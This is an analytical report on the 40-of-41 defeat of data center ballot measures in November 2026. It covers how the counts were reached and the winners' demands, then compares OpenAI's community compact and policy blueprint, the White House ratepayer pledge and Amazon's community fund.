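# How AI companies responded to the data center ballot defeats of November 2026

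## What voters decided on 3 November 2026

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers. They sided against the data centers on 40 of the measures, Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Ohio held 21 of the votes, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each. The same night, Democrats who had campaigned against the rapid construction of data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

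The results matter most to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power and build the largest data centers, and to Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's companies. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published promises to communities that host data centers.

### What a data center needs from a town

According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a data center holds rows of servers along with storage and networking equipment. Those built for AI can be very large. Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Such a site also needs hundreds of acres, a grid connection, local and state permits, and often a lot of water for cooling.

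Developers often ask for tax breaks as well. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost close to $3.3 billion. In return, a town can expect jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) contrasts these benefits with voters' worries about water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Residents may learn of a project late because companies often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar the officials from revealing the project's details.

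States authorize and regulate both local zoning and local incentives, as LeRoy (2026) explains in *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*. A company that wants to build on farmland will usually need the council to rezone the land, and sometimes to annex it first. Residents can intervene at either step, by voting in a referendum on something the council has already approved or by collecting signatures to put their own rule on the ballot as an initiative. By September, Ballotpedia had found 38 of this year's measures, 31 of which had qualified through citizen petitions, according to Montminy (2026) in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies.

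Voters in Trenton, Ohio, passed a ban on data centers that blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center, as Nissley reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). The ban also leaves in doubt a second facility, which the developer Prologis was already building.

Instead of refusing a data center outright, a town can negotiate a community benefits agreement, a court-enforceable contract that requires the developer to provide stated benefits to the community. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements. A town can also gain time with a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers.

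### The measures by kind

Bonatesta sorted the 41 measures by what they would have done:

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers entirely | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban them in part, for instance only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Bring unzoned land under zoning | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
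| Require voter approval of large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition (non-binding) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Require extra review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |
| Express support (non-binding) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezone land from residential to industrial | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
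| Add data centers to an area's approved uses | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |

The partial bans mostly turn on size. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, Trapnell reports. Meta's Piqua site at its full 1.4 gigawatts would be 56 times over that line. (Trapnell also lists five Ohio towns with outright bans where Bonatesta has three, probably because Ballotpedia files a ban with even narrow exceptions as partial.)

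Voters approved three data center moratoriums, all in Maine, where North Berwick, Peru, Wells and Wiscasset had measures on the ballot. The fourth town adopted a partial ban. Some coverage overstated the number of moratoriums. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described voters "approving dozens of data center moratoriums".

Residents want data center bans in city charters because a council can generally repeal its own ordinance at a later meeting, whereas changing a charter, which is a city's constitution, normally takes another popular vote. In July, leaders in Edgewater, Florida, considered letting voters decide on a permanent ban, as Baker reported in *Edgewater could let voters decide whether to ban data centers citywide* (2026). They put the question on the November ballot, and in September they unanimously passed their own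 ban. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Edgewater approves ban on AI data centers as Orange County weighs moratorium* (2026), they wanted to act before any company sought to build. Voters still added a ban to the charter in November. In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and Ruddock reports that all ten passed.

Perry's Issue 16 is the only measure about tax breaks. It keeps the existing incentives but requires developers of hyperscale data centers, the industry's term for the very largest, to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain ones.

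Voters approved 27 of the 28 proposals to restrict data centers and rejected all 13 proposals to permit or support them (see table). Nine of these 40 results were advisory, so the legal effect was more modest than the vote counts suggest. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the effect by writing that every place except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Grove City, for example, only requires a public vote on projects above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

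### The exception in Harwood

Harwood is a town of about 940 people, ten miles from Fargo. The Fortune article *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presented it, with some exaggeration, as the one town in America that voted in favor of data centers.

The measure was a charter amendment on how the city approves large industrial projects of any kind. Before approving a qualifying project, the city would have needed an independent professional review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, fuller disclosure to residents, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105.

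In September 2025, Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a multibillion-dollar data center that the Texas company Applied Digital is now building. The amendment would not have affected that project. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, has objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. Voices of Harwood, the group that supported the amendment, also disputes that reading and says that a campaign against the measure played a major part in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The result still sets Harwood apart from everywhere else on the list, because a large majority declined to add a layer of review.

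### Why the published counts differ

News outlets reported different tallies of the election night results. Nearly all of them are based on two lists. Ballotpedia's has 41 measures, and the one kept by the polling firm Redbud Consulting on its website, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), has 45.

Late on election night, Redbud's tracker showed that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading, with roughly a dozen places yet to report, according to a Stateline story carried in Whalen's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). The next day, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported a fuller tally from the same tracker, in which 33 restrictions had won, six were leading, one had lost and five had no results.

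On the morning of 4 November, Curi used Ballotpedia's first returns to report that about two dozen of the 41 proposals were restrictive ones that had passed. This made the result look much worse for the restrictive side than it was, because it left out "no" votes on proposals to allow or endorse data centers. In the final count, voters passed 27 restrictive proposals and rejected 13 permissive ones, for a total of 40 defeats for data centers.

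By 8:45 a.m. on 5 November, Montminy had tallied all 41 of Ballotpedia's measures at 40 to 1. Stanciuc reported the same tally that day, using Ballotpedia's figures and results gathered by CNBC.

The odd one out is 43 to 1, which appeared in Axios on 5 November in a second report, Curi's *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (2026). Curi names no source for it, and it cannot describe a list of 41. It does fit Redbud's 45 with one place still to report. That is an inference, but the later scores point the same way. Fortune wrote on 7 November that one measure of 45 had gone the industry's way, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), and LeRoy wrote on 12 November of 44 out of 45. (The link LeRoy gives for this figure leads to Ballotpedia's article, which has 40 of 41.)

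Redbud Consulting started with Ballotpedia's list but also drew on county election offices, local reporting and a September roundup by the firm MultiState. These additional sources probably account for the four extra questions on its list. Recall elections probably don't explain the difference, because Redbud includes only questions that are themselves about data centers. That rule would exclude the Piqua vote that removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the Meta project.

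For most purposes, 40 of 41 is the best figure because anyone can check it. Bonatesta's categories add up to 41, and their counts for Ohio (21) and Illinois (seven) match the totals Trapnell reported separately. Some articles mention 13 states, which is the total for the whole year. Six earlier measures, all of which went against data centers, and three more due in December bring the year's count to 50 measures.

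The reported average of 75% in favor of restrictions is harder to check. Curi does not explain how it was calculated, and Mahoney and LeRoy both give 77%. Redbud publishes a median, which counts a village and a city equally, and a pooled share of all votes. The 75% and 77% may therefore be different statistics, or the same statistic on different days. Leaving out Harwood, where only 24% backed the restriction, would not close the gap, since it would raise a simple average of 44 results from 75% to only about 76%.

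The available individual results make an average in the mid-70s believable. A co-founder of Conserve Ohio told Ruddock that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton passed with more than 70% of the vote. Earlier this year, Monterey Park, California, banned data centers with 88% of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The average covers people who voted in a few dozen mostly small places, and is separate from the NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community.

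### What the new governors had promised

Reports of the three governors' races use "pause", "moratorium" and "halt" almost interchangeably, and the promises behind the words differ a good deal.

Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, made the most definite pledge. Curi reports that she promised to keep a moratorium on data center construction in place until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, in the session that ends in mid-2027. During the campaign she had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, Ruddock writes. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits.

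This leaves two things unclear. Abbott's order concerned permits, and a halt to permits does not by itself stop a site that already has them, so "keeping" a moratorium on construction could mean continuing his order or going beyond it. The moratorium would also last until the laws exist, with no fixed end date. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year, and if it passes nothing by mid-2027, the moratorium would continue. Curi does not report what Hinojosa would do then.

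In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a statewide pause in data center construction. Ruddock doesn't say how long the pause would last or what would end it, so we can't assume that Hinojosa's terms apply. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, for the first time since 1996.

Curi says only that Ohio's governor-elect favors restrictive policies and that their form is not yet clear. LeRoy lists Ohio among the states where winning candidates called for moratoriums but does not name the candidates, so this does not establish that the governor-elect pledged one. A separate campaign to amend Ohio's constitution to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to gather the required 413,487 signatures by July. According to Montminy, its backers now aim for November 2027.

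### The demands the winners shared

Across these races and others, Curi found that many of the winning candidates wanted similar things from the companies:

1. Companies pay for the infrastructure their data centers need and bring their own power, so that the cost of new strain on the grid does not fall on ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's bills.
2. Tax breaks for data centers end, and existing ones face repeal.
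3. Companies show that they will ensure environmental and labor protections.
4. NDAs stop, along with anything else that looks like a secret deal.

The list is a reporter's summary, and no candidate ran on it as a joint platform. Some of the demands match the positions of named politicians. James Talarico, the new senator-elect from Texas, called for ending the state's sales tax exemption, and Hinojosa's conditions include water, air and electricity. Curi does not say who supports the labor demand, or how many of the winners would insist on all four demands. Some new state leaders had gone further and campaigned on the importance of binding agreements.

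## OpenAI's promises to host communities and its proposed rules

On 5 November, OpenAI published two documents that cover most of what the winning candidates had asked for. The National Community Compact lists promises about future US data centers that OpenAI will own and operate. The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint proposes laws and utility rules for all developers, including OpenAI's competitors. ("Compute campus" is the company's new name for a large AI data center site.) The documents differ most from the candidates' demands on tax breaks, where OpenAI proposes disclosure and repayment rules but many of the winners want to end the breaks.

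### OpenAI's case

OpenAI introduced both documents in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The company argues that more computing capacity in the United States would make AI cheaper to deliver and available to more people, and that the communities hosting this capacity should have "a clear say".

On money, OpenAI's position is that ratepayers should not subsidize a data center. In a letter to Governor Abbott of Texas on 7 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "AI infrastructure should pay its own way". It also offered the state and local communities information about its projects' electricity use, water use and public incentives. (Abbott ordered the halt to data center permits six weeks later.)

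OpenAI also wants the law to hold other developers to similar rules. Two days before the vote, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the company would propose state legislation in the hope of setting a new industry standard. A developer that volunteers to pay for a new substation spends more than a rival that lets the utility spread the cost across its customers, and the two may be bidding for the same land. A law that made both pay would remove that disadvantage and give the town less reason to worry about which company builds there. This is probably OpenAI's best argument, and it works even for people who distrust OpenAI, since the law would bind OpenAI too.

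OpenAI has a practical reason to care about community support. In April, it wrote that it and its partners were looking at potential sites across the country, beyond their initial goal of 10 gigawatts, and it listed community support among the things a project needs, along with power, land, permits, transmission and workers. After the ballot defeats of 3 November, community support may be the hardest of these to get.

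### The National Community Compact

OpenAI pledges to pay for the electricity its sites use and for the additional infrastructure needed to serve them, as Sataua (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* for Fortune. Paying for the electricity is simpler because its use is metered. Infrastructure means substations, power lines and sometimes power plants. Utilities normally recover these costs over decades through the rates they charge all their customers, so households can end up paying for a power line built for one data center.

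It is hard to decide which costs a data center has caused. A substation at its gate serves only that data center, but a high-voltage line fifty miles away serves many customers, and regulators have to divide the cost among them. A company can sincerely believe it pays its full share under one method while a consumer advocate using another finds that it doesn't. Curi cites an October report by Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, which found that major tech companies were not covering the full infrastructure costs of their data centers.

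A project can also shrink after the utility has built for it. OpenAI promises financial assurances to protect other customers if it delays, reduces or cancels a project. A financial assurance is money the utility can draw on, such as a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment for a 1,000-megawatt data center and expects to recover $40 million a year for 15 years (ignoring interest). Without an assurance, if the developer builds only half the project and pays in proportion to its size, other customers must cover the remaining $20 million a year. If the developer cancels after three years of full payments, they must cover the remaining $480 million. The amount of protection depends on the size of the assurance. In this example, a $100 million letter of credit would cover two and a half years of payments.

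The compact also provides for water plans. A useful plan would cover where the water comes from, how much the site will draw on the hottest day of the year and what happens in a drought. Peak demand can matter more than the yearly total, because a town has to size its pumps and treatment works for the peak. Water use depends heavily on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water and comparatively little power, while closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid and often needs more electricity for fans and chillers. Residents therefore need both the water and electricity figures to see whether the company is saving one by using more of the other.

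OpenAI promises to report both for each site. Company-wide totals would be of little use to a town, since a company can use a modest amount of water overall and still strain one small aquifer. OpenAI had already made similar promises for two large projects. In Pike County, Ohio, it committed to reporting annually on local hiring, community investment, water use and project-related energy use. In Effingham County, Georgia, it plans annual independent audits, according to the Data Centre Magazine article *OpenAI*. The audits should be more useful to residents than a report OpenAI writes about itself.

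Under the compact, OpenAI will also publish its construction plans and commission independent noise studies. A thorough study measures the background sound at nearby homes before construction, models what the fans, chillers and generators will add, and checks those predictions once the site is running. The usual decibel scale for environmental noise gives little weight to low frequencies, so a data center can comply with a noise ordinance and still produce a hum that neighbors hear in bed. Whether a study helps residents depends on what the company must do if it finds too much noise.

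OpenAI promises not to require public officials to sign an NDA as a condition of discussions or negotiations, which answers one of the voters' most specific complaints. It keeps what it calls narrow protections for security, trade secrets and other sensitive information. Few people would object to secrecy about a site's security systems, but a company may also regard expected power demand as a commercial secret, and that is one of the first numbers a neighbor wants. OpenAI has promised to report a running site's electricity use, so it could hardly use the exception to hide that. But residents most need an estimate before a council votes on a rezoning, when there is no usage to report.

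Most data center jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished. Curi writes that, for this reason, jobs won't be enough to win communities over. OpenAI argues in the blueprint that specialized equipment and recurring hardware upgrades can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers. This is plausible, since owners of AI data centers replace chips far more often than buildings, and new chips can require new wiring and cooling. The argument doesn't show how many of the workers will be local, but a county could find out from annual hiring figures like those OpenAI has promised in Ohio.

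Finally, each campus is to have its own local compact, which is supposed to contain the numbers, while the national document sets the minimum. Ohio is the clearest example. OpenAI says it will keep meeting with residents, officials, schools, businesses, labor organizations and community groups there, and that the resulting Ohio Community Compact will turn its general principles into "specific, public measures".

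### The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint

Some of the blueprint's proposals would turn OpenAI's own promises into rules for every developer. Others concern electricity supply and would do the most to help OpenAI build faster.

The blueprint's cost rules would make large electricity customers cover the costs they cause. Regulators often do this with a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for customers above a certain size. Common terms include a long contract, collateral, an exit fee and a minimum bill that the customer owes even if it uses less power than planned. In the example above, a minimum bill set at 80% of the planned amount would bring in $32 million a year from the half-built data center instead of $20 million, leaving other customers to cover the remaining $8 million.

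Such a tariff would also help serious developers. Some companies ask several utilities for power for a single project, and the utilities can't easily tell which requests are real. When utilities require a large deposit, speculative requests tend to drop out, and the utilities get to the remaining ones, presumably including OpenAI's, sooner.

Flexible grid connections would speed things up more directly. Before a utility connects a large customer, it checks whether the grid could serve that customer in the worst hours of the year, such as a heat wave or a winter cold snap. If not, the customer may wait years for new lines and power plants. A customer that accepts curtailment, meaning a cut in its electricity supply when the grid is short of power, can sometimes connect before they are finished. A data center can make the cut by pausing the training of AI models, moving work to another site,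 or running on batteries or generators. (Generators would bring back some of the noise and air pollution that neighbors object to.)

On 2 November, the day before the vote, OpenAI announced a program under which its future campuses would use less electricity when the grid is under strain (*Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*). The company cites a projection that US data center capacity will exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030. It also concedes that such flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026).

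The blueprint addresses both. Faster approval of new transmission lines would give OpenAI more places to build, because the lines would carry power from regions that have it to sites that need it. Incentives for clean electricity would encourage developers to add supply. OpenAI was asking for more power long before the vote. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. The next month, in a filing to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) put the US addition at 51 gigawatts, about an eighth as much, and argued that limits on electricity threatened America's lead in AI.

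Some of the proposals could still help ratepayers despite that history. Flexible connections can get the company its power sooner and let the utility avoid building plants that would run for only a few hours a year. Transmission lines can lower prices for everyone if the costs are fairly divided. The clean electricity incentives fit less well with the idea that data centers should cover their own costs. If taxpayers help fund new power plants, some of the benefit goes to whoever buys the most electricity.

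The remaining proposals would not speed up OpenAI's construction and might cost it money. One would require disclosure of the tax incentives that developers receive. Another is for clawbacks, clauses that let a government recover a tax break when the company misses its obligations. For a clawback to work, the original agreement has to state an obligation that officials can check, such as 150 permanent jobs by 2030, and specify how much the company repays if it creates only 90. The government then has to check whether the company met the obligation. Disclosure helps because residents need to know about a tax break before they can demand its repayment.

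Both measures leave the tax breaks themselves in place, so they would not satisfy winners such as James Talarico.

### Two counties

The most detailed example of OpenAI's approach is Project Camellia, the data center it plans in Effingham County, near Savannah. The site will eventually require 3.2 gigawatts. OpenAI says it has committed to pay the project's full infrastructure and electric-service costs, and its agreement with Georgia Power includes up to 1,000 megawatts of curtailment.

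Newsroom America reports that OpenAI compares those 1,000 megawatts with the average demand of roughly 700,000 households. At that rate, the whole site at full load would use as much electricity as about 2.2 million households. The maximum cut is 31% of that load, so in the worst hour of a heat wave the data center could still draw 2,200 megawatts, and Georgia Power would need to have that much available. The value of the arrangement also depends on how many hours a year the utility may ask for the cut and how much notice it must give.

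OpenAI also cites a Georgia Power projection that customers will save about $950 million a year from 2029. For a typical household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the estimated benefit is at least $15 a month, or $180 a year. A huge new customer can lower other people's bills because many of a utility's costs are fixed. If the new customer pays more than it costs to serve, the surplus helps cover fixed costs that the other customers would otherwise bear alone.

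The projection covers all of Georgia Power's large-load agreements and expected growth, of which Camellia is one part, so OpenAI can't take credit for all of the savings. Such savings are also usually relative to what customers would have paid otherwise, so actual bills could still go up. Georgia's newly Democratic Public Service Commission will also have a say in what the utility charges.

OpenAI says it has committed $80 million to the county beyond its tax payments. Of this, $4.8 million (6%) is a grant for free school meals for all 14,000 students in the county, or about $343 per student. If the grant covers one school year of 180 days, that is $1.90 per student per day, less than a school lunch normally costs, so the grant presumably supplements federal meal funding. Curi also lists parks and first responders among the causes that OpenAI's community money will support.

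The grant no doubt appeals partly because the sums are large for a school district and the benefit is easy to notice. But meals are a yearly expense and a data center may stand for decades, so parents would reasonably want to know what happens when the grant runs out. Susan Kraut, who heads the county's Chamber of Commerce, told Data Centre Magazine that the project could also bring work to local contractors and, over time, diversify the county's revenue and reduce pressure on homeowners.

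In Pike County, Ohio, families told OpenAI that childcare was a priority, and the company committed $6 million to it. That is sensible in a place that expects many new jobs, since parents can't take them without childcare. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*, the developer SB Energy will own and operate the 8-gigawatt data center, with OpenAI as its customer. The project therefore falls outside the wording of the national compact.

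### What was new in November

Much of the compact repeated promises OpenAI had been making to host communities since January. That month, it published a plan for the places where it was building under Stargate, its data center program with partners such as Oracle and SoftBank.

| Date (2026) | Where it applied | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| January | Stargate sites | Pay for energy infrastructure; local job training; environmental investments at each site |
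| 7 August | Texas | Share information on electricity, water and public incentives |
| August | Pike County, Ohio | Annual public report; an Ohio Community Compact |
| Before the vote | Effingham County, Georgia | Pay full service costs; annual independent audits; a Georgia Community Compact; curtailment of up to 1,000 megawatts |
| 2 November | Future campuses | Cut electricity demand when the grid is under strain |
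| 5 November | Future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates | The National Community Compact |

The pledge to pay for energy infrastructure dates from the January plan, in which OpenAI said it would fund additions to local grids or secure its own energy supply so that its sites would not raise electricity prices. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details of this commitment, and of a similar one by Microsoft, were still unclear. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* also promised OpenAI Academies, training programs adapted to each site. It said OpenAI's partners in Wisconsin would spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration.

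Saline Township in Michigan was among the places named in the January plan. Protesters still rallied on 30 July against the data center that Related Digital is developing there for Oracle and OpenAI, though one rally can't show what most residents thought.

OpenAI's November pledges mostly extended promises it had made to one state or county at a time, applying them nationally to future sites that it owns and operates. The terms on NDAs, the independent noise studies, and the attempt to write cost and disclosure rules for the whole industry appear to be new, although OpenAI (2026) had included infrastructure and energy in its general policy agenda in June. OpenAI says it was working on the new pledges before the vote, as Moon noted in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (2026) for Engadget.

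As of 5 December, OpenAI appears to have published no follow-up, such as a first local compact under the national terms or the text of a model bill.

### The dispute over "compute campus"

The new name drew more ridicule than anything else in the announcement. According to Curi, some policymakers and consumer advocates saw it as a gimmick. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Fortune that "you can't rename your way out of a problem" and compared the change to Facebook's decision to call itself Meta. He thinks a new name works best after the product has improved. He also objects to this particular name because people associate a campus with a university and will instead find servers and power equipment. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expects the term to confuse residents at first and then make no difference. He said they would still see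 "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy bills.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Curi that the renaming was meant to "provoke that conversation". The company's more substantial defense is that the term describes an economic role beyond the buildings. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wants the sites to support lasting local jobs and development, and wants communities to have a say in how they are built. Adamson's point about timing still seems right. The name will have been fair if the upgrades keep local electricians employed for twenty years, but OpenAI is asking people to adopt it before there is any such record.

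### Lehane, Altman and Brockman

Lehane has been the company's main voice on the vote. He wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". He also acknowledged there that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control over their futures.

In an interview with Axios published on 5 November, Lehane compared the turnaround AI needs to President Clinton's re-election in 1996, two years after Republicans routed the Democrats in the midterms. "A lot happens in two years," Lehane said, adding that smart people take messages from voters and respond to them. He believes communities will accept data centers if companies make it clear that the projects can be durable and economically transformative. The comparison is optimistic. It implies that companies can recover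 from the ballot results by changing course, and it leaves aside the possibility that some towns don't want a data center on any terms. Before the vote, he had told VandeHei and Allen that the local debates were "democracy in action" and that communities should hold companies accountable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears to have made no public statement about the ballot results.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has personally donated to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described AI super PACs "backed by OpenAI" and the investment firm a16z as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The phrase "backed by OpenAI" is too loose for Brockman's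 donations, because the money was his own and not the company's. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, an NPR report (Bond and McDaniel, 2026), describes tens of millions of dollars of industry spending that reflected competing visions of AI's future.

In its blueprint, OpenAI asks state legislatures to write stricter rules for data centers, while Brockman, its president, is helping to fund a campaign against legislators who wanted stricter rules for AI. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the blueprint covers land, power and tax breaks, while state AI rules cover what the technology may do and what its makers must disclose or test. State legislators may still not find that distinction reassuring.

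## What Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta offered communities

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta appear to have made no new promises to the communities that host their data centers in the month after the vote. Most of what they offer dates from earlier in 2026. In March, all four companies and OpenAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. OpenAI's largest competitors had already said they would cover their electricity and infrastructure costs when OpenAI promised to do so in November.

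### The case for keeping the existing programs

A company that already pays its power costs and spends money locally may not need to announce anything new after a ballot defeat. By November, residents could begin to check whether Microsoft was keeping its January promises, for instance by asking the local college whether the training courses exist. Nobody can yet check a promise made two days after a defeat, and residents may suspect that the company will drop it once the pressure eases.

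Many of the benefits also take years to arrive. A power contract can run for more than a decade, and a training program has to turn out several classes of graduates before it makes much difference to a local job market. If a company rewrites its terms after every election, a town can't easily tell which terms apply to it. The companies also have to think about bargaining. If they improved their offers whenever a town voted no, other towns would have good reason to vote no first. (This is a worry for the companies more than for the towns.)

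Voters rejected data centers on 3 November even though these programs already existed. Amazon announced its community fund a month before Trenton, Ohio, voted to block the annexation of land for an Amazon data center. The vote totals don't show whether many people in Trenton had heard of the fund. If few had, Amazon should carry on and explain itself better. But if they knew about it and still didn't want a data center, a bigger fund probably wouldn't help.

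### The White House pledge on electricity costs

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his 2026 State of the Union address, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers* (2026). Seven companies signed it on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists what they agreed to do:

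- build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centers
- pay for all the upgrades to power delivery infrastructure that the data centers require
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity
- work with grid operators to make backup generation available in emergencies
- hire and train people from the communities where they build and operate

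The third of these terms probably protects ratepayers most. It works like the minimum bill in OpenAI's blueprint, but the minimum could be 100% of the planned amount. At that level, the developer of the half-built data center in the earlier example would still owe the full $40 million a year, and other customers would owe nothing extra.

The promise of new power generation matters because a large buyer that relies on existing plants can raise prices for everyone else. How much it helps depends largely on when the new supply is available. A company could pay for a solar farm that produces as much electricity in a year as its data center uses, but the data center would still need other plants every night. The White House summary does not specify whether new supply must match demand hour by hour.

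Accounts of the pledge differ on which ratepayers the companies promised to protect. Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) describes a guarantee that data centers will not raise household electricity costs. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also spoke of residential consumers in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* includes commercial customers as well. The difference would matter to a bakery or a small hospital, since regulators could in principle spare households by shifting costs to businesses.

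The pledge is voluntary, as Nilsen reported for CNN. In the proclamation, Trump wrote that the companies will "voluntarily negotiate" their separate rates, and he named no penalty for any company that doesn't.

In July, Trump expanded the pledge to utilities, data center developers and state leaders. The White House collected their reactions in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). The expansion was sensible because technology companies can't set their own electricity rates, which utilities propose and state regulators approve. American Electric Power, which serves part of Ohio, said its operating companies had signed the pledge. Vincent Sorgi, who runs the utility group PPL, said that PPL had been early to adopt "enforceable tariffs" for large customers with regulators' approval. Such a tariff binds a data center owner even if the owner hasn't signed the pledge.

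Governor Brian Kemp of Georgia also signed. His elected successor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned for a statewide pause in data center construction, so his signature may have little effect after he leaves office.

### Amazon

Amazon appears to have made no public statement about the ballot results by 5 December. A month before the vote, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had set out the company's position in a long post on its site, *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). Garman compares data centers to the interstate highways that the federal government began building in 1956. He argues that AI will matter as much to the economy and national security as the highways did, and that the countries that lead in AI will gain the most from it. He counts more than 100 moratoriums under consideration across the country and warns that by enacting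 them the United States "could be writing its own losing ticket" in the race.

Garman also says that taxpayers funded the highways, while private industry is "picking up the tab" for data centers. That fairly describes who pays for construction, but it leaves out tax exemptions, which cost a state money just as spending does. Amazon doesn't seem to have offered to give them up.

In the same post, Garman introduced Built Together, a program that will invest more than $1 billion over five years in communities where Amazon has data centers. The money will go to education, job training, water and energy conservation projects and other local priorities (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*, Associated Press). According to the same article, Garman said Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion over the past three years in communities with a large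 data center presence.

Amazon's past spending comes to at least $333 million a year, and the new program to at least $200 million a year. Amazon may be counting different things in each, and both figures are minimums, so the program isn't necessarily a cut. But it doesn't look like an increase either, unless it comes on top of the earlier spending. D'Innocenzio also reports that Amazon expects $220 billion in capital spending on data centers and other technology in 2026. The fund's minimum of $200 million a year is about 0.09% of that, though a rural school district could still do a great deal with a small share of the fund.

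**Power costs.** Amazon's promise to cover its own costs predates the fund. In June, it told a state governor in a letter that it covers its own energy infrastructure costs, and it later said it agrees that all data centers should. The company has taken part in rate proceedings, where state regulators set electricity prices, in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia. Amazon says it pays for new transmission lines and substations through long-term agreements with utilities that include minimum demand charges, a form of minimum bill.

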